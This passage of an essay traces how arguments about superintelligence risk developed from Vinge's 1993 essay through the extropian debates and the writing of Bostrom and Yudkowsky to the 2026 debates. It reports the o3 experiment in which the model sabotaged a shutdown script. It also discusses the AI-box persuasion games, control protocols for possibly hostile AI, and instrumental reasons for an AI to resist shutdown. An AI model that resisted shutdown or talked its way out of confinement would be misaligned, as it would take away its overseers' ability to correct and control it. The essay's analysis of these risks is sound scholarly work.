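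If Leitl was right, programmers could build a friendly AI and still lose control of its descendants. If one copy in a million had an error that mattered, the chance of at least one such error in a million copies would be about 63 per cent. However, computers can check copies far more reliably than cells can, and most errors would produce a broken program instead of a successful rival. Leitl granted that a deliberately fragile design might keep its copies from changing, but he thought this needed "Lots of complex assumptions". His objection is most serious for AIs that people or other AIs modify on purpose, because checking copies for errors won't prevent deliberate changes.

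### How far "ignored" is fair

In the 1998 comments, the extropians ignored Vinge's warning about confinement and almost completely ignored amplification as a safeguard. Yudkowsky did mention extinction, more bluntly than Vinge had, but he did not regard it as a reason to stop.

The two main groups in the symposium passed over the danger for opposite reasons. More and Hanson did not expect a sudden takeoff, so they saw little reason to plan for one. Yudkowsky expected one but trusted the result. Taking the warnings seriously required believing both that superintelligence could come quickly and that it might not be kind. Vinge seems to have been the only participant who clearly gave weight to both possibilities. Leitl was on Hanson's list of invitees but did not comment.

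The email list as a whole did not ignore the warnings. Clements and Yudkowsky discussed confinement in 1999, and in September 2000 Leitl told Molloy to read the archives because "we've talked about this before." Within a month, Atkins and Leitl had argued about whether augmentation could keep pace with AI, and Rogers and Fabulich had argued about how useful a confined AI would be.

It is harder to tell what most members believed. Leitl told Molloy that many people thought AI was safe, and added, "That's why I'm worried." Yudkowsky remembered being alone in defending rapid self-improvement against "the legions of Hansonians". Both were describing their opponents during an argument, so neither account is a reliable guide to how many members held each view. The surviving archives also contain only part of what members said to one another, and they overrepresent the people who posted most. Even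 when they show that somebody raised a danger on a certain day, somebody else may have raised it earlier.

### The debate of January 2026

More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met again online on 9 January 2026, with the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described them as "Four longtime friends with different views" and told people to expect better questions instead of reassurances. Two accounts of the edited recording agree on the main positions. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) openly sides with the transhumanists against Yudkowsky, while Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary with more quotations.

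Extinction was now the main subject. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built by methods its makers can't see into would kill everyone, and that this danger was not limited to today's language models. More did not claim that the risk was zero, but he argued that people must also weigh the harm of not building AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might prevent those deaths.

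The disagreement depends on how much delaying superintelligence would reduce the chance of extinction. Suppose ageing kills 40 million people a year and superintelligence would end those deaths at once. During a ten-year delay, 400 million people would die of ageing, or about 5 per cent of the people now alive. Someone who counts only people now alive could justify the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about five percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks it could reduce the chance by far more than that, and More does not. Anyone who also counts future generations needs a much smaller reduction. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky said that the four differed in their predictions and not in their values, and he seems to be right.

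More asked a sharper version of Molloy's question, which was why many AIs with different designs and training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", would treat you the same way as a machine with one such objective would. He added that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This explains why variety alone doesn't make AIs friendly, but Yudkowsky has to argue separately that none of them would be.

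Sandberg took a position between the two. He favoured several imperfect layers of protection, each covering gaps in the others, but conceded that they would eventually fail. He also pointed out that natural selection produced humans, who came to want many things besides descendants, and suggested that AI might likewise become something richer than its makers intended. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that. Sandberg's example is an odd one to find reassuring, because a maker who wanted only descendants would consider humans a failure.

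The four discussed bans in more detail than anyone had in 1998. Vita-More asked what should happen if somebody broke an agreement not to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that if the United States and China had agreed to stop and North Korea had not, the two should bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. Max More objected that only a worldwide authoritarian government could enforce such a ban, and that such a government would itself be a catastrophe. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people suppose, but that AI would become harder to monitor than nuclear weapons as it needed less equipment.

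Vita-More wanted people to give machines' preferences some weight instead of keeping the machines "purely on a chain", in Stellar Moments' paraphrase. Mindplex likewise argues that AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves. Vinge also expected captive machines to escape, but he never suggested that better treatment would solve the problem. Better treatment could help only if a machine had something to gain from bargaining with people.

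The extropians finally considered amplifying human intelligence as a safeguard. Yudkowsky was sceptical about merging with AI, but he had "some hope" for making humans smarter, because many of them are already friendly and it is easier to check whether they have stayed that way. Sandberg favoured copying whole human brains into computers, and Yudkowsky was fairly receptive to that too. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people who would modify one of their number, watch what changed and proceed very carefully. The other ninety-nine would limit the power of a fast, copyable mind that might otherwise escape control, so the plan depends on their being able to stop the one they have improved.

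## What did later writers on AI risk keep, drop and add?

Later writers on AI risk mostly agreed with Vinge that nobody could confine a superintelligence for long, that it might arrive suddenly, and that competition would make restraint difficult. Few of them accepted that the world after its arrival cannot be analyzed. They added an account of a superintelligence's goals, which the 1993 essay lacked, and most of the argument now depends on that account.

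It is harder to establish how much they owed to Vinge personally. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two most influential, both commented on his essay in 1998. Yudkowsky has also written that reading a passage in one of Vinge's story collections as a teenager settled what he would do with his life. But their papers rarely cite Vinge, and when they do, it is usually for something other than his warnings.

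### Citations and resemblances

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden disasters, behind others including nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He cited Vinge there, but only among seven works on the prospect of superintelligence. For the danger, he cited a draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

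In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom cited Vinge and Hanson's symposium for the hypothesis that superintelligence might emerge suddenly. He cited Yudkowsky again when he doubted that an isolated computer could contain it. His main paper on machine motives, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), doesn't cite Vinge. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he calls Vinge's essay "seminal" but stops using the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many confused meanings.

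In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog about three schools of Singularity thought, Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the word and with the claim that the future is unpredictable. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) cited Vinge only for the name. In 2013 Yudkowsky began a long paper on the intelligence explosion by citing I. J. Good. More people now use Vinge's word than his argument. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted great abundance in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity".

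Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, tried to trace who had each idea first. His timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), credits Vinge with one argument, that physical confinement would fail because a superintelligence would outsmart its keepers. Good had made a similar argument in 1970, when he warned that people might not be able to switch such a machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must monitor the machines' "motivation", which is closer to what later writers proposed than anything in Vinge's essay.

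| Vinge's claim | Early version in the timeline | Later work | Debt to Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will improve themselves very fast | Good, 1959 | Bostrom, 2003 | Cited |
| Nobody can predict the result | Julius Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Cited, with criticism |
| Rivalry defeats restraint | D. F. Jones and C. M. Cade, 1966 | Bostrom, 2002; Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Resemblance only |
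| Keepers cannot confine a superhuman mind | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2003 | Resemblance; he cites Yudkowsky |
| Amplifying people is worth pursuing | None listed | Bostrom, 2002 | Resemblance only |

Writers who didn't cite the essay may still have been influenced by it, especially those who had argued about it for two weeks. Lukasiewicz came first, but Vinge probably reached far more of these writers. The safest conclusion is that Vinge helped to interest them in the subject, while they built their case for danger largely from other material.

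### Yudkowsky changes his mind

By September 2000, Yudkowsky had decided that an AI's friendliness would depend on its programmers. *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, treats making an AI friendly as an engineering problem. Its title refers to AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes.

Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because the AI would outgrow them. He also thought it "conservative" to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. He meant "conservative" in the engineering sense, since a designer who wrongly expects confinement to fail loses very little. Vinge was just as pessimistic about confinement, but he didn't base a design on that pessimism.

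Some of Yudkowsky's earlier optimism survived. He wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, because it would understand what they were trying to achieve and could improve on their philosophy. Late in 2002 he realised that building such a machine was harder and more dangerous than he had thought, and he now considers everything he wrote up to that year obsolete.

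Yudkowsky (2006) opened his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* by warning that people "conclude too early that they understand" AI. He quoted Vinge's passage about the speeded-up dog and thought that comparing species might be the nearest analogy available. But he found the comparison little use for working out detailed stories, and took from it mainly the advice to get Friendly AI right. He turned Vinge's point about foresight into a reason for care beforehand, since people who can't predict or correct what a greater mind does have to choose its goals carefully before it exists.

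Yudkowsky's 2007 text on three schools of thought about the Singularity shows how far he had moved from Vinge. One school, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, extrapolates smooth curves of progress. Another, which he traced to Good, expects intelligence to improve itself explosively. He put Vinge alone in the third, the "Event Horizon" school. Yudkowsky thought the schools' moderate claims supported one another but their strong claims conflicted. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 claims to outguess superhuman minds and assumes that those minds won't speed up the trends.

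The distinction is useful but unfair to Vinge, who also argued for an intelligence explosion and so belongs in two of the schools. The text also leaves out what he said about extinction, confinement and rivalry, so a reader who knew him only from it would think he had argued only that the future is unknowable.

Yudkowsky and colleagues later hoped that designers could guarantee what an AI was *trying* to do, even though nobody could guarantee the result. That was reasonable for a chess program like Deep Blue, which people wrote line by line, but it is much harder to achieve for a neural network, which its makers can only partly interpret.

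### Confinement, speed and rivalry

Yudkowsky tested his doubts about confinement by playing a confined AI himself. In each of his "AI-box" games, he spent at least two hours typing messages to a volunteer who had resolved not to release him. The first two volunteers, in 2002, let him out. He later played three more games for money and won one of them. He never published the conversations.

In 2003 Bostrom called the first games "preliminary experimental evidence" that a superintelligence could persuade its handlers to free it. The evidence is thin, because there were only a handful of games and the volunteers risked little by giving in. But Yudkowsky had only human intelligence, so the games still count against the idea that firm resolve is enough to keep a superintelligence confined.

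In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided methods of controlling an AI into limiting what it can do and shaping what it wants. He thought limits such as boxes and tripwires could help for a while, but that any lasting solution had to shape the AI's motives. Some researchers have since returned to limits, with methods for getting useful work from an AI that may be hostile while a weaker, trusted one checks its output. These methods are mostly meant for systems not much more capable than their overseers, so they don't really contradict Vinge's doubts about confinement.

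Bostrom also kept the fast takeoff. In his 2003 paper he thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and in the book he gave the question a simple form:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of intelligent effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all its own research, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and *I* grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion as *I* rises, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and

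*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *kI*₀*t*).

This becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kI*₀), which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Vinge's definition didn't require one. Physical limits would stop the growth before that point. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely because he expected recalcitrance to be low near the human level.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. An explosion in software alone would need no new factories. If software stalled, improvements in chip technology and production could still produce an explosion, but it would start more gradually. This partly answers Max More, who had argued that a superintelligence would have to work through the physical economy. That constraint would slow the start of a chip-driven explosion, but would not necessarily limit how fast it later became.

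Vinge had presented competition as a reason for fear, but some later writers who accepted his argument treated it as a reason to build superintelligence first. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it was "probably impossible" to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect people. He counted intelligence augmentation among the protective technologies. He also included superintelligence, because it could guard against nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. In 2003 he recommended building it "with great care, as soon as possible." The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* likewise marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign.

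Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman later built a small model that shows the danger in this. Each team has some level of capability and gives up part of it for safety, *s*, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe if it wins. The team with the most capability left over wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the most safety the leader can afford is

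*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of being safe. If *e* is 0.4, the chance is 50 per cent, and if *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. Vinge treated rivalry as a fixed fact about people, but in the model its effects depend on how close the race is and how much the rivals dislike losing to each other, and governments can influence both.

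### The missing account of goals

Bostrom's 2012 paper sets out in two theses the account of goals that Vinge never gave. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may have no room for complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

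The thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's 1996 hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom argued that the thesis can hold even if there is moral truth, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires, or it might understand morality and have some stronger desire. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

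Under the second thesis, instrumental convergence, agents with many different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already developed the idea. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets*, Bailey (2007) reported that Omohundro, speaking at that year's Singularity Summit, predicted that self-improving AIs would seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. Bostrom lists five intermediate goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

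The case of shutdown is simple enough to write down. Let *p* be the chance that an AI's goal is achieved if it keeps running, *q* the chance if people switch it off, and *c* how much resisting would itself reduce the chance of success. The AI has a reason to resist when

*p* − *q* > *c*.

This argument doesn't assume that the AI fears death, and it holds equally for an AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It doesn't hold for every goal. If others could finish the job just as well, *p* and *q* are equal. An AI whose goal was simply to obey a shutdown order would also achieve that goal by stopping.

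Even an AI with a modest goal could have a use for more resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them in a minute, but it could then use more matter and energy to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the last. But if checking had no downside for the AI and it had nothing else to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

Under Vinge's strong claim, people could not know what a superintelligence would want or what would happen, so they had no more reason to fear than to hope. The two theses together give them a reason to fear. If most possible goals lead a superintelligence to gather resources and remove threats, people can expect trouble without knowing its goal, because they live on those resources and might switch it off. Harm is then likely unless somebody gets the goals right. Bostrom claimed to foresee only the machine's intermediate aims,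 not its methods.

A rough way to write this is

P(harm) = (1 − *g*) × *h*,

where *g* is the chance that the goals are right and *h* is the chance that a superintelligence with wrong goals does terrible harm. Convergence is an argument that *h* is high. Orthogonality shows only that *g* need not be 1. If *g* is one half and *h* is 0.9, the risk is 45 per cent, and if *h* is 0.2, it is 10 per cent. Most later disputes are about one of these two numbers.

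The writers who adopted this account relied little on Vinge's hope that superior minds might follow the Meta-Golden Rule. They relied instead on the idea that a mind with a good goal would protect that goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, a mind with a bad goal would keep it too, so a great deal depends on which goal the mind is given first.

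Something like Vinge's rule survives in one of Bostrom's footnotes. A superintelligence might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and this could affect how it behaves. The simulator would be the superior mind whose approval the rule requires. But the simulated superintelligence would have to guess what the simulator wanted, and kindness to humans is only one possibility.

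### From possible goals to trained goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, while the risk depends on which minds developers make. Bostrom noted this difference and used it to warn that a good goal might be hard to instil, but critics use it to question the risk. In a 2024 essay, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the argument that bad goals are likely because they far outnumber good ones.

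Image recognition illustrates their point. Neural networks routinely recognise pictures they haven't seen before, though counting alone would give no reason to expect this. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort a thousand pictures into ten categories, and fewer than one in 10⁷⁶⁰ of them gets at least nine-tenths of the pictures right. Networks succeed because training strongly favours some solutions over others. We can therefore infer very little about *g* from the number of possible bad goals.

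I think this answers the argument from simple counting, but it doesn't show that training favours the goals people want. A picture classifier only has to give the right answers. An AI that aims to help people and one that aims for high scores may give the same answers throughout training, and behave differently only when the second finds a way to score well without helping. Developers need to know which one they have, and they can't learn that from good behaviour in training.

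Experiments on shutdown have the same ambiguity. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 some mathematics problems and warned it that a script would soon shut the computer down. o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then stated explicitly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Convergence predicts that a system will hold on to its task, but the model evidently didn't value the task above everything else, since it gave way to a clearer instruction.

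Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that dangerous behaviour by AI was a real risk but by no means inevitable. He objected that the theoretical argument for this risk assumes an AI with a single narrow goal, whereas real models have a more complicated psychology, much of it absorbed from human writing. He did not find this wholly comforting, since a model might also absorb the motives of fictional villains.

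### The argument since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put *g* near zero for any superintelligence built with current methods. Their main analogy is with evolution, which selected humans for passing on genes, but humans came to like sweet things and invented artificial sweeteners. They argue that training an AI to be helpful will likewise give it preferences that resemble helpfulness only until it has better options. They also think *h* is close to 1. The arguments about goals are recognisably those of the 2000s, but Yudkowsky has reversed his view of regulation.

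The philosopher William MacAskill disputed both numbers. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, can choose training data, run experiments and look inside a model. He also argued that an AI with imperfect goals would not necessarily try to seize power, because it might prefer a safe bargain with people to a gamble on taking everything. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in capability, an assumption the book hardly defends. She argued that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from failures that don't kill them.

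Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress has a last moment before an AI could defeat humanity and a first moment after. A safety method has to work the first time an AI has that power, on a system more capable than any people have tested it on. They are right that such a moment exists. But how well earlier tests predict whether the method will work then depends largely on how much the AI has changed since those tests, so Collier's question about speed still matters. Hanson and More pressed Vinge on the same point in 1998.

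Leading researchers remain divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His suggestion revives Vinge's hope for kindness, but developers would have to build it in. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, founded an organisation that year to develop AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own.

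Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that intelligence brings no desire to dominate. He is effectively using the orthogonality thesis as reassurance, but he also has to reject instrumental convergence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton doubt the premise that change will be rapid. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expect AI to change the world over decades as institutions slowly adapt, which is close to what Max More called a surge.

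Michael Nielsen has changed his emphasis more than most. In 1998 he doubted that intelligent machines would want to take control, and looked to physics for limits on what they could do. In "ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal" (2025), he treats the machine's wishes as secondary. He worries mainly that a deep understanding of nature gives people the power to destroy as well as to build. A superintelligence might discover cheap ways of causing a catastrophe, and an obedient one would explain them to anyone who asked. Work on making AI obedient could even make things worse, because it produces AI that customers want and so speeds up development.

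Nielsen's argument holds only if such cheap methods exist and defences do not improve just as fast. Nobody knows whether such methods exist. If he is right, making *g* equal to 1 for the machine's owner would still leave everyone else in danger.
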